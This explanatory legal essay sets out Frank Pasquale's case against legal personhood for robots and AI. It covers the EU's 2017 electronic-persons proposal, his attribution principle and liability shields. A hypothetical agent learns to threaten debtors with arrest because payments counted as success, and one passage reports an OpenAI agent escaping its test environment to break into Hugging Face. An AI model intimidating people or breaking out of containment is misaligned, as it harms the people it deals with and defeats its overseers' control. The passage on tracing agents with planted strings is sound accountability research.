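# Frank Pasquale's case against legal personhood and rights for robots and AI

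## Legal personhood and the European Parliament's 2017 proposal for electronic persons

Frank Pasquale is an American legal scholar who writes about artificial intelligence and algorithms. eCornell, Cornell University's online teaching arm, lists him as Professor of Law at Cornell Tech and Cornell Law School. His books include *The Black Box Society* (2015) and *New Laws of Robotics* (2020). He argues that AI systems and robots should not have legal personhood or rights, and that every such system must be traceable to the people or companies that made, control or own it.

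The European Parliament made the best-known official suggestion to the contrary in 2017, when its members asked whether the law might one day treat the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" that pay for the damage they cause. This suggestion is part of the background to Pasquale's argument but did not prompt it. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) conclude that the closest legal analogy to robot rights is the rights of companies, which long predate any European plan for robots. The Parliament's text is still worth reading closely because its drafters had to decide what a robot's legal status would include.

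### What a legal person is

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold its own rights and duties. Human beings have that status because they are human. Lawyers call all other legal persons "juridical" persons, and the usual example is a company. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, also lists temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the entire ecosystem of Ecuador. He sees little doubt that a state could grant AI systems legal personality.

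The law treats companies as persons because this makes it easier for groups of people to do business and for others to deal with them. If fifty investors ran a railway without forming a company, each would have to sign every contract, and an injured passenger would have to sue them all. A company can own property, borrow and make contracts in its own name, it outlives its founders, and it gives creditors and victims a single defendant. Most companies also have limited liability, so investors lose no more than they put in if the company cannot pay its debts. Lawmakers accept that creditors and victims will sometimes not be paid in full because they want to encourage investment. A company can be a legal person without limited liability, and British law still permits unlimited companies, whose members must make up the shortfall if the company fails.

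Legal theorists disagree about what makes a company a legal person, and Chesterman asks how each theory would apply to AI. On the aggregate theory, a company is a group of people who want to deal with outsiders collectively, which fits a robot badly because there is no such group. On the fiction and concession theories, which he treats as one, a company is a person because the legal system chose to make it one for some purpose, and a legislature could make the same choice for a machine. Realists hold that a company exists as an independent agent before the law recognises it, which suggests that an entity might deserve personality rather than simply be granted it. Chesterman thinks legislators and judges mostly behave as the fiction theory predicts. He quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1926 that "person" signifies "what law makes it signify". If that is right, studying a robot's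 inner workings cannot show whether it is a legal person, and it is more useful to ask what anyone would gain by making it one.

*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) also describes legal personhood as divisible, giving the example of children, who are persons but cannot vote. A company in the United States can own property and commit crimes but cannot claim the right against self-incrimination. Ecuador's constitution gives nature rights but no duties. Chesterman points out a problem with giving machines that cause harm duties but no rights, though the arrangement looks attractive. A machine that owes damages must own something to pay them with. If a central fund pays on its behalf, the arrangement is compulsory insurance and the machine's legal personality is a formality.

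### The gap Parliament saw

The European Parliament adopted its resolution on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The resolution did not make law. The Commission, the European Union's executive, drafts nearly all EU legislation, and Parliament can only request a proposal, as it did here.

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) argues in recital AB that as robots become more autonomous, they become less like simple tools in the hands of a manufacturer, operator, owner or user, so the ordinary liability rules may no longer be enough. Recital AF states that where a robot can make autonomous decisions, the traditional rules "will not suffice", because they would not make it possible to identify who must pay. The reason given in recital AI is that robots that learn from their own varying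 experience will behave in ways nobody can foresee.

Suppose a care robot works properly when it leaves the factory, learns over several months in a patient's home to move faster, and knocks the patient down. The owner followed the instructions, and the manufacturer says the robot was sound when sold. A negligence claim fails if neither the owner nor the manufacturer could have foreseen the fall. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, the patient had to prove the damage, a defect, and that the defect caused the damage. Writers on the subject use the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which an autonomous system does harm and nobody is responsible under existing rules.

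Parliament's own account, though, casts doubt on how wide the gap was. Parliament conceded in Recital AD that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. It explained in paragraph 54 that strict liability requires proof only of damage and of a causal link to the robot's harmful functioning, so the harm need not have been foreseeable. A legislature could have closed the gap in the care-robot case by making the owner or the maker strictly liable, without creating a new kind of person. It would only have had to choose which of the two to hold liable. Chesterman thinks writers often overstate such gaps.

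### Paragraph 59 and its hedges

In paragraph 59 the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine "all possible legal solutions" and gave six examples. Most amount to motor insurance adapted for robots. Producers or owners of certain kinds of robot would have to insure them, and a compensation fund would pay where no insurance did. The Commission was to consider whether one fund should cover all smart robots or each category should have its own, and whether contributors should pay once, when a robot goes on the market, or throughout its life. Each robot would have a registration number linking it to its fund, so anyone dealing with the robot could look up the fund's limits and the names and functions of its contributors. Pasquale's attribution principle, the fourth of his laws in *Humanizing Automation* (Issues in Science and Technology), would likewise require every robot to indicate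 its creators, controllers and owners. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund, or who jointly took out insurance, might in return have limited liability.

In the last item, 59(f), members asked the Commission to consider creating, "in the long run", a legal status under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

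The list puts limited liability for makers and owners at 59(c), separately from electronic persons at 59(f), so the Commission could have taken up either one without the other. 59(f) also includes no source of money for an electronic person to pay for any damage. The obvious source is the compensation fund, and if so, Chesterman's point about formality applies in full. A sympathetic commentary on the robotics website Robohub comes close to agreeing with him, treating electronic personhood as a purely functional notion meant to make registration, insurance and management easier. On that reading, the robot is just a label for a fund, and the proposal is more modest than its name suggests.

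Parliament also hedged the proposal heavily. Paragraph 56 places responsibility on human beings rather than robots, "at least at the present stage". Under paragraph 52, any solution the EU chose should not restrict the type or extent of damages, or the forms of compensation, merely because a non-human agent did the harm. This protection excludes damage to property, so it would have allowed a cap on claims for a wrecked car but not for a broken leg. In the annex, which sets out what they wanted in the future directive, members call for registration, compulsory insurance and a fund, but do not mention electronic persons.

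### What changed between the draft and the vote

An earlier draft was bolder. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member steering the file through the legal affairs committee, published it on 31 May 2016. *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016) proposed electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to make good damage. The adopted text omits the mention of rights and adds the phrase "in the long run".

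Other edits matter as much for the question of who pays. Delvaux had written that the greater a robot's autonomy, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be", which would have rewarded a company for building a machine that nobody could control. Paragraph 56 of the adopted text reverses this by making the robot's trainer more responsible when the robot has greater autonomy or learning capability, or has been trained for longer. Delvaux had also wanted the compensation fund to handle investments, donations and payments made to robots for their services, "in the interests of the robot". Members deleted this provision, which was the clearest sign that anyone thought of the robot as having interests. One change was worse for victims. The draft made strict liability the rule, while the adopted text lets the Commission choose between strict liability and a "risk management" approach, which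 focuses on whoever was best able to minimise the risk.

The legal affairs committee softened the proposal before sending it to the full Parliament in January 2017. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the version the committee sent, already contains the later wording on electronic persons and human responsibility. It also contains a seventh option, missing from the adopted text, that would let consumers claim collectively against the manufacturers of malfunctioning machines.

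The clause on electronic persons survived varied objections in the debate on the eve of the vote, recorded verbatim in the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017). Delvaux opened by insisting that robots are not human beings and that nobody proposed to treat them as such. Dita Charanzová dismissed electronic persons as science fiction. Kaja Kallas opposed both strict liability and electronic personality because she thought users should carry some responsibility. Gilles Lebreton and Arne Gericke, from groups on the right, objected that manufacturers would escape liability, which is also Pasquale's central complaint. Jan Philipp Albrecht, for the Greens, wanted a natural or legal person behind every decision a robot makes.

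### The experts' open letter

Opposition outside Parliament gathered around Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois and a member of the ethics committee of France's national research centre. In October 2016 she had completed a study of European robot law for Parliament, *Règles européennes de droit civil en robotique* (Nevejans, 2016). She found legal personality for robots unhelpful and inappropriate in that study, according to *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. When the Commission began drafting its AI strategy, she feared that it might include electronic persons, and she asked colleagues to help stop the "drift" in her appeal for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (Nevejans, 2018).

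More than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics had signed the open letter against the proposal by mid-April 2018, and 257 had signed by early June, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). Cuddy (2018) reported in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* that they called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

The signatories, whose reasoning UP' Magazine printed in full in *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, first rejected the claim that liability for damage by autonomous robots would be impossible to prove. They said it rested on an overestimate of what robots could do. They then considered three models for the new status and rejected each. If the law modelled the robot on a human being, the robot would acquire human rights, such as rights to dignity and even pay, which would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.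 The company model would require people to represent and direct the robot, and a robot has none. A trust, in which one party manages property for another's benefit, would also need a human trustee and would leave the liability question unsolved.

The argument from human rights is weaker than the argument about companies. It depends on legal personhood bringing every right and duty with it, but companies and children are legal persons with only some of them, and the text adopted in 2017 offered robots no rights. The argument about companies is that a company answers a lawsuit through its directors and lawyers, and an electronic person would also need somebody to act for it. A statute could appoint a human representative, but people would still be running the electronic person, which raises the question of why they should not be the defendants.

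The signatories did not argue in the printed letter that makers and owners would use the new status to avoid paying, a claim close to Pasquale's position. Journalists raised this point. Gizmodo's article on the letter noted that corporate personhood protects owners and employees from liability and asked whether manufacturers of robot persons would get the same protection.

### Later European law

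The EU's institutions did not take the idea further. In October 2020 Parliament passed three more resolutions on AI, covering ethics, civil liability and intellectual property, and in all three it refused to give AI systems legal personality. *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, an article from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, praises Parliament's diagnosis of the problems but calls the refusal a mistake. But *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) finds that more recent European reports, directives and declarations point instead to the dangers of treating AI as if it were human.

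The Commission meanwhile worked on the liability of people and companies. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove that an AI system caused their loss. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The EU did pass a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which replaces the one from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must also consider its ability to keep learning after sale, the difficulty Parliament had raised in recital AI. The patient knocked down by the care robot would still have to show that the robot was defective, but would sue its manufacturer.

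## Pasquale's attribution principle: every robot must have an identified responsible party

Pasquale's fourth law of robotics, the attribution principle, addresses the problem of identifying who is responsible for a machine that causes harm. The patient in the care-robot case can sue the manufacturer only after finding out who it is, which they can do by checking the maker's plate on the robot. But a software agent that contacts people over the internet may carry no name, and even the best liability rule is of little use to a victim who cannot tell whose agent did the harm.

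### From Balkin's three laws to a fourth

The principle began as an addition to a list by Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale. In October 2016 Balkin gave a lecture at Ohio State University that drew on Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Asimov had imagined in 1942 that engineers would program three rules into every robot: do not harm human beings, obey them, and protect your own existence, in that order of priority. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, Balkin (2016) argued that real laws of robotics should bind the people and organisations that use robots.

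Balkin used the term "homunculus fallacy" for the false belief that there is "a little person inside the robot or program" with good or bad intentions. Suppose a bank's software turns down loan applicants from one part of town. Someone who commits the fallacy will ask whether the software is prejudiced. On Balkin's view, the useful questions are about the bank, such as who chose the data and who gains from the refusals. According to Gorgoni's *Stay Human* (2020), Balkin thought the mistake was so tempting because machines now do jobs that people used to do. People therefore credit machines with human intentions, then shift responsibility onto them from whoever put them to work. Balkin compared these machines to the golem, a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life in Jewish legend, and wanted the law to target the rabbi rather than the golem.

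His own three laws therefore set duties for the operators of algorithms. Operators must deal fairly and in good faith with their clients and users, they have duties to the wider public, and they must not make other people bear the costs of their activities. He compared a breach of the last duty to pollution and called it "algorithmic nuisance".

Pasquale's *Toward a Fourth Law of Robotics* (2017), a reply to Balkin in the *Ohio State Law Journal*, proposed a fourth law to make Balkin's three viable. They needed one because nobody can hold an operator to a duty without knowing who the operator is. Gorgoni gives the original wording as "A robot must always indicate the identity of its creator, controller, or owner". In his 2020 book, Pasquale changed "or" to "and" and allowed for several creators, controllers and owners. A company could have met the 2017 version by naming any one of them, which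 would help little where one firm builds a system and another runs it.

Under the book's other three laws, robots and AI should complement professionals rather than replace them, should not counterfeit humanity, and should not intensify zero-sum arms races. In *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from the book, Pasquale directs all four laws at the people who build robots, because lawmaking works that way in practice. He told the philosopher Evan Selinger, in Brooklyn Law School's *Why we must democratize AI to invest in human prosperity* (2021), that he shares Asimov's concern for human welfare but also wants human control over robots to be widely distributed.

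### What the creator has to do

Besides disclosure, the principle requires every system to have a designated party responsible for what it does. Pasquale accepts that some robots will evolve away from their owners' intentions as they interact with people and other machines. The original creator must therefore build in constraints that record these influences and prevent bad outcomes. Anyone who hacks or disables the constraints becomes responsible for the robot's wrongdoing.

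In the care-robot case, the manufacturer would have to build in a record of whatever taught the robot to move faster and a top speed that learning could not override. This partly answers the European Parliament's worry about robots that learn, because a manufacturer can set a speed limit even if it cannot predict what a robot will learn in a patient's home.

These duties apply before anyone gets hurt. Gorgoni calls the approach "responsibility by design", modeled on privacy by design, and explains that Pasquale did not want to rely on compensation alone. Damages depend on weighing costs and benefits, and Pasquale doubts that anyone can put a price on the alarm people feel at some of the ways algorithms change social relations.

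Pasquale concedes that accidents with "out of control" robots may be unavoidable, but he thinks that requiring a responsible party would "help squelch" projects that risk them, which he considers potentially as dangerous as unregulated engineering of viruses. His reasoning seems to be that someone who wants to release a self-copying program and see what happens would first have to find a person or company willing to answer for it, and few would agree. The rule is a weaker deterrent to someone who would ignore it and release the program anonymously.

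### An agent with several makers

Suppose a research lab publishes an open model that anyone may download, run and alter. A software company uses it to build a debt-collection agent, which it sells to a chain of gyms. After some months, the agent starts threatening gym members with arrest over unpaid fees. Later, a hacker breaks in, switches off the agent's safeguards and has members pay their fees into his account.

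When the lab publishes the model, it is the only creator, so only its name has to be disclosed. The software company then becomes the creator of the agent, and since the 2020 wording allows for several creators, the agent should probably identify both firms. It is less clear which of them is the "original creator" who must build in the constraints. The software company is the better candidate, because it decides what the agent can do and remember, while the lab cannot control copies that others have downloaded. The lab might still be responsible for a flaw in the model itself.

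The gym chain becomes the agent's controller when it starts using the agent, and it is also the owner if it bought the software outright. Its name goes on every message beside the other two. If its managers told the agent to threaten people, the gym chain is responsible for the threats.

The case is harder if nobody told the agent to do so. Perhaps staff marked every conversation that ended in a payment as a success, and the agent learned that threats worked. The log should show this. If the software company set no limit on what the agent could say, it failed in its duty as creator. If it set one, and the gym chain ignored repeated warnings that the agent was pushing against it, more of the blame falls on the gym chain. Even if both firms took every reasonable care, the designated party would still have to answer, because Pasquale wants some person or entity to be responsible even for unavoidable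 accidents.

After the break-in, the hacker is responsible for the diverted payments, and the firms remain responsible for the earlier threats. But the messages carry the firms' names and not the hacker's. Taken literally, Pasquale's rule releases the firms from responsibility for the diverted payments and leaves members with a claim against a hacker they cannot find. It would even reward weak security, since an easy break-in would end the software company's responsibility. A court could avoid this result by relying on the creator's duty to prevent bad outcomes. Safeguards that any competent hacker can switch off hardly satisfy that duty, so the software company could be liable alongside the hacker.

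### Why a robot cannot name itself

Pasquale's fourth law requires a robot's creator to be named, so a robot could not be its own sole responsible party, even if it might be said to control itself. In an interview for The Jakarta Post's *New laws of robotics needed to tackle AI* (2019), Pasquale said that self-driving cars, autonomous drones and trading bots all "have to be attributed to a person", though he also accepted a corporation. He therefore allows the responsible party to be an artificial legal person, but not the machine itself.

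The public register in paragraphs 2 and 59(e) of Parliament's resolution would have served much the same purpose as Pasquale's fourth law, and would also have shown victims where compensation could come from.

### Three names and one bill

A gym member who sees three firms named on a threatening message still does not know which one to sue, or for how much. A legislature could settle this by designating the gym chain as the responsible party, since members already deal with it, and letting it recover its payments from the other two firms. The fourth law allows this solution but does not require it.

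*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that firms agree beforehand which roles carry accountability, so that nobody has to look for a single decisive actor after something goes wrong. That is sensible between businesses, but an agreement among the three firms cannot bind a gym member who never signed it. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act classifies risks without assigning responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate. Negligence and product liability law still apply, so the member has a remedy, but courts would have to work out each firm's share case by case.

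Two reviewers of the 2020 book also asked who would enforce the new laws. Squitieri, in *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age*, found that the book said little about enforcement and thought the enforcement it did describe relied too heavily on federal regulators, at the expense of the American states. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, asked which government agencies could impose deadlines and penalties on the technology companies.

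### Finding out whose agent it is

Beer, in *Robo laws*, an early response to the book, thought the fourth law already looked hard to achieve. One reason is that software is easy to copy. Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run many copies at once. *AI Identity* adds that agents often keep no memory between sessions to which an identity could attach. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of two agents built from the same release, which share both a version label and a digital fingerprint of the weights. Knowing that the debt collector runs on the lab's model is therefore not enough to identify the gym chain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving each running copy a lasting identifier and logging its actions and the messages it exchanges with other agents. Such a log would contain much of what Pasquale wants creators to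 record.

Under Pasquale's principle, an AI agent's identifier must lead to a responsible party. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) compares several schemes for registering agents. Some of the identifiers that the legal scholar Noam Kolt surveys show only that an AI agent took part in an activity. The standard tier of Kevin Werbach's plan would record the agent's function, its autonomy and the firm responsible for deploying it, and would reward registration with legal protections. *Law at the Speed of AI* itself proposes tying each agent to an identified legal person, very similar to Pasquale's designated party, and to the documents that define the agent's authority. The EU's AI register records a system and its provider, so a register of that kind would list the software company but not the gym chain.

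Registers do not help identify people who never register. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) considers agents that disclose nothing, and finds that the evidence is split between the victim and the company hosting the underlying model. The victim sees what the agent did but not whose it was. The company has records of every request and the account behind it, but does not know which session caused the harm. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed something wrong in its evaluation, but nobody connected the two until the investigations came together.

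Chocron and colleagues propose using a planted clue to trace an agent to the account behind it. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive string where the agent will read it, for instance an invented reference number in a support message. The agent passes the string to its model as it works. The investigator then asks the hosting company to search its logs for that string within a narrow period, and the match reveals the account. An operator who expects this can rewrite incoming text before the model sees it, so for such cases the researchers hide the clue in something the agent needs, such as the combination of topic and tone in a phone call. In their tests, the simple strings worked almost perfectly against operators who were not trying to hide, and the subtler clues still worked against those who were.

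This method is the most concrete progress on anonymous agents so far, but it needs a hosting company that keeps logs and cooperates, so it does not cover operators who run an open model entirely on their own machines. It also traces the agent only to an account, which may not belong to the culprit. If the hacked debt collector were still running on the gym chain's account, the search would lead to the gym chain. That would be enough to get the agent shut down, but the hacker would remain unknown.

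The method also departs from Pasquale's wording, because the operator stays anonymous until something goes wrong. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) takes a similar position. It describes an identity system in China in which people prove their identity once and then link each agent to it separately. It argues that operators have legitimate privacy interests, and that constant visibility to platforms and trading partners has well-documented drawbacks. A name that the authorities can obtain afterwards may be as good for compensating victims as a name on every message. It does less for Pasquale's wider aim. He complained to Selinger that the public barely understands how AI comes to serve the corporate interests behind it, and a name available only to the authorities would not change that.

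None of these schemes has yet been shown to work in general use. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said in November 2025 that identity systems for agents were at an early stage and that it was too soon to say whether they would work at scale. The 2026 proposals are more detailed but are still mostly designs and experiments.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, doubt that naming responsible people would be enough, even if it worked. They agree with Pasquale that the law needs to link each act of an AI to some human being, a link they call "thin identity". But everyone who risks liability has a reason to make that link hard to follow, and starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing a person's identity. Even when the person is found, they may be abroad or unable to pay. Their main objection is that a careful owner often cannot foresee or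 supervise what an agent does. If a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, they argue, nobody would want a legal system that could punish only Walmart, and the law likewise needs some way to penalise the agent itself. The comparison assumes that an AI agent would change its behaviour to avoid a penalty, as most employees do. This is plausible for an agent that needs money and computing power to reach its goals, but it is still a prediction.

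Arbel and colleagues' remedy is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal person like any other company except that AI systems would run it. Every valid act would carry a digital certificate unique to that A-corp. Its owners would have to be identifiable humans, and the public record would show any change of ownership. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Voluntary adoption would not be enough, so Arbel and colleagues want legal mandates, enforced at points such as access to American markets and to computing power.

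An A-corp that also disclosed who built its systems would satisfy the fourth law and still be a legal person. The attribution principle therefore rules out robots with no identified responsible party, but not every kind of electronic person. To reject an A-corp, Pasquale has to show that its separate legal personality would do harm even when everyone knows who owns it.

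## How personhood could shield makers and owners from liability

Pasquale argues that legal personality can shield the people or company behind a harmful act from liability. A victim may know who owns a robot and still have no claim against the owner.

Suppose a legislature makes delivery robots legal persons, and one of them runs over a pedestrian. The pedestrian sues the robot, and the maker blames the robot for the harm. The robot owns only what somebody gave it, so a large claim empties its account. A court can do little else to it, because prison is no punishment for a robot and its maker can build another. The pedestrian bears whatever the robot cannot pay. The maker could foresee this when it designed the robot, so it had less reason to spend money on safety.

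At a Vatican robotics conference in 2019, Pasquale told the news agency AFP that robots must be attributable to a person or company, because courts can punish people but "we don't know how to punish machines". He thinks companies are already punished too lightly. In the interview, published by The Jakarta Post, he complained that the authorities fine a company such as Facebook but never make any individual pay or go to prison, and that robots that can't be attributed to anyone would make this worse.

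Making a robot a legal person would shield its maker only if a second rule released the maker from liability. A waiter is a legal person, yet a customer he scalds can sue the restaurant, because employers are liable for what their employees do at work. A law could likewise make the robot a person and keep its maker liable too. The rule releasing the maker might come from a statute, like the limited liability in paragraph 59(c) of the European Parliament's resolution, or from judges who decide that the robot's own choice broke the causal link between the maker's work and the injury.

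Roman law could limit a master's liability for a slave's dealings without making the slave a legal person. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, discusses the *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave trade with. The legal theorist Ugo Pagallo calls the arrangement a "proto-limited liability company" because people who dealt with the slave could generally recover no more from the master than the fund contained. Whether a robot is a legal person therefore matters less to a victim than whom the law releases from liability.

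### A €2 million injury

Suppose the pedestrian's injuries cost €2 million. The maker has €50 million and has put €500,000 into an account for the robot, which the maker gets back if there is no accident. The robot has a 2% chance of causing such an accident during its working life, and a better €12,000 sensor would halve that risk. On average the sensor would prevent €20,000 of harm (1% of €2 million), so it is worth fitting. The figures are invented, and the table assumes that the maker pays any insurance premium.

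| Who is liable | Pedestrian receives | Left unpaid | Maker's average saving from the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | €2 million | nothing | €20,000 |
| The robot alone | €500,000 | €1.5 million | €5,000 |
| The robot, fully insured, premium follows risk | €2 million | nothing | €20,000 |
| The robot, fully insured, same premium for all robots | €2 million | nothing | nothing |

When only the robot is liable, the maker cannot lose more than €500,000, so it saves money by leaving the sensor out. The pedestrian is left €1.5 million short, although the maker could pay more than thirty times that sum.

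Full insurance compensates the pedestrian, but its effect on safety depends on how the premium is set. Leaving aside its own costs, an insurer that inspects the robot would charge about €40,000 without the sensor and €20,000 with it, so the maker would fit the sensor. If the insurer charges the same for every delivery robot, the maker has even less reason to fit the sensor than when the robot had no insurance.

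Supporters of electronic persons can still make a good case for compulsory insurance. Many drivers could never pay for a serious injury themselves, but motor insurance compensates their victims. An insurer that covers ten thousand robots also sees more accidents than any one court, and can refuse to cover a model until its maker fixes it. Insurers will judge new kinds of robots badly at first, because those robots have no accident record. A legislature could restore the maker's incentive to design safe robots by letting the insurer recover its payouts from a maker whose design was at fault. But the maker would then be liable, and it is hard to see what the robot's legal personality would add.

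The table also makes maker liability look better by assuming that the pedestrian would win. If a responsibility gap defeats a negligence claim, the pedestrian may get nothing from the maker, compared with €500,000 from the robot. Money set aside for the robot could also remain available if the maker went bankrupt. These are advantages over a law that requires fault, but not over strict liability backed by compulsory insurance, which would pay the pedestrian in full in both situations.

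### Earlier artificial persons that could not pay

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant gave the fullest legal version of the argument in 2017, in response to Parliament's resolution. They think lawmakers should give an artificial person each right or duty only if it serves the purposes of the legal system. A duty serves no purpose if nobody can enforce it, and they examined past attempts to enforce duties against artificial persons.

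Their main example is the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to corner the world tin market. The Council ran up debts that it could not pay after the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors sued the member states in the English courts and lost. The creditors' contracts were with the Council, and the House of Lords found no rule in English or international law that made the states liable for its debts.

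Courts sometimes disregard a company and hold its owners liable, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. This power is a reason to worry less about the liability shield, because a maker who gives a robot far too little money for the risks it runs seems a suitable case for it. But Bryson, Diamantis and Grant doubt that it would help many victims. They cite two American scholars of company law, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who compared veil piercing to lightning, calling it "rare, severe, and unprincipled". Veil piercing also depends on finding the people who directed the company, and an advanced robot may have had nobody directing it since it left the factory.

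They add that a law could require the robot's creator to fund an account for it, but the account could run out of money, and courts have no sanction for a bankrupt robot comparable to jailing a bankrupt person. They expect companies would build robots specifically for the activities that carry the most legal risk.

The Tin Council case supports a narrower conclusion than the one Bryson, Diamantis and Grant draw from it. The creditors lost because nobody had settled in advance whether the member states would be liable for the Council's debts. A legislature that created electronic persons could say in one sentence whether their makers and owners were liable for them. The creditors had also chosen to deal with the Council and could have asked for guarantees, which a pedestrian injured by a robot could not have done. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant accept that very careful planning might produce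 a way to hold robots to account, but they argue that the likely gains do not justify the risk.

Chesterman agrees that legal personality could reverse accountability. He argues that a company's decisions lead back to human agents and shareholders, whereas the engineers behind an electronic person would program autonomy into a system and then disclaim control. He would prefer traceable code, strict duties of oversight and compulsory financial security. AI systems also don't need personality to do business, since American laws on electronic transactions already validate contracts that software makes for its user. But he would allow companies built around AI systems, provided that any limit on liability is transparent and the ordinary rules of company law apply.

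### One company per robot

Pasquale also leaves room for companies, which is hard to reconcile with his complaint about them. A maker could form a separate company for each robot, put €500,000 into it, and have the robot display the names of the maker and the company. This would satisfy the attribution principle, but if the law held only the small company liable, the pedestrian would still be €1.5 million short.

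New York's highest court dealt with a similar scheme in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966). A taxi owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. The court held that an injured pedestrian could not sue him personally just because the company that owned the cab had too little money.

Pasquale could reply that companies at least have directors whom a court can fine or imprison, even if he thinks this happens too rarely. He could add that a maker remains liable for a defective design no matter which company owns the robot. Both replies are sound, but the second would also hold for a robot person if the legislature kept makers liable. His argument is therefore strongest against any thinly funded entity that takes the blame for a richer one, and a robot person would be a new and convenient example. In the AFP interview he specified "a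 corporation made of persons", which suggests that he would not accept a company with no people in it.

### A company run by software

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law may already permit such a company. A founder sets up a limited liability company, or LLC, and signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members. The program runs the company, which can still own property, make contracts and be sued. A model statute that many states have adopted dissolves an LLC after ninety days without members, but Bayern reads it as allowing the operating agreement to override that rule. Other lawyers dispute his reading.

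If Bayern is right, software-run legal persons can exist even if a legislature refuses to create electronic ones. His argument gives Pasquale's opponents a reason to say that the ban comes too late. He also describes what Pasquale fears, an entity with limited liability and no owner for a court to reach. The remedy would be a change to company law, such as requiring every LLC to have a human member or carry insurance.

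Judges are unlikely to make a robot a legal person without a statute. The legal scholar Nadia Banteka searched American case law from 1809 onwards for decisions on what makes an artificial entity a legal person, and selected fifty-three, ten of them from the Supreme Court. Judges relied on a statute that made the entity a person in 47% of the cases, and on the entity's ability to sue and be sued in 40%. Autonomy, which academic supporters of AI personhood consider very important, came up in only one case. Some judges, mostly in state courts and federal trial courts, also considered whether the entity was made up of individuals, which a robot is not.

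Banteka points out that part of this reasoning is circular, because an entity can sue only if the law already treats it as a person. She concludes that the case law prevents courts from conferring personhood on AI. Her figures do not fully support that conclusion, because they record how often judges mentioned a ground in disputes about other kinds of entity, and a judge can mention a ground without treating it as essential. The figures do suggest that the decision belongs to legislatures. Bayern's LLC would pass the two most common tests, since a statute makes it a person and it can sue and be sued.

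### Blaming the chatbot

Air Canada came close to using the defence Pasquale fears. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, and the airline refused Moffatt's claim.

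Christopher Rivers decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. He wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

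The phrase about a separate legal entity is Rivers's reading of Air Canada's position, though people often quote it as the airline's own. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. On that argument, it would not have been liable for information from a human in its call centre either. The decision does not bind other courts, and it is weak evidence that companies are eager to treat their software as a person. It is better evidence that a company that tries this can still be held liable under ordinary negligence law.

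California has since banned the defence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm" alleged by the plaintiff. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an earlier version of the bill in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The committee cited *Moffatt* as an attempt at the defence but knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. It supported a ban partly because, as in the sensor example, companies that face liability have a financial incentive to test their products and make them safe.

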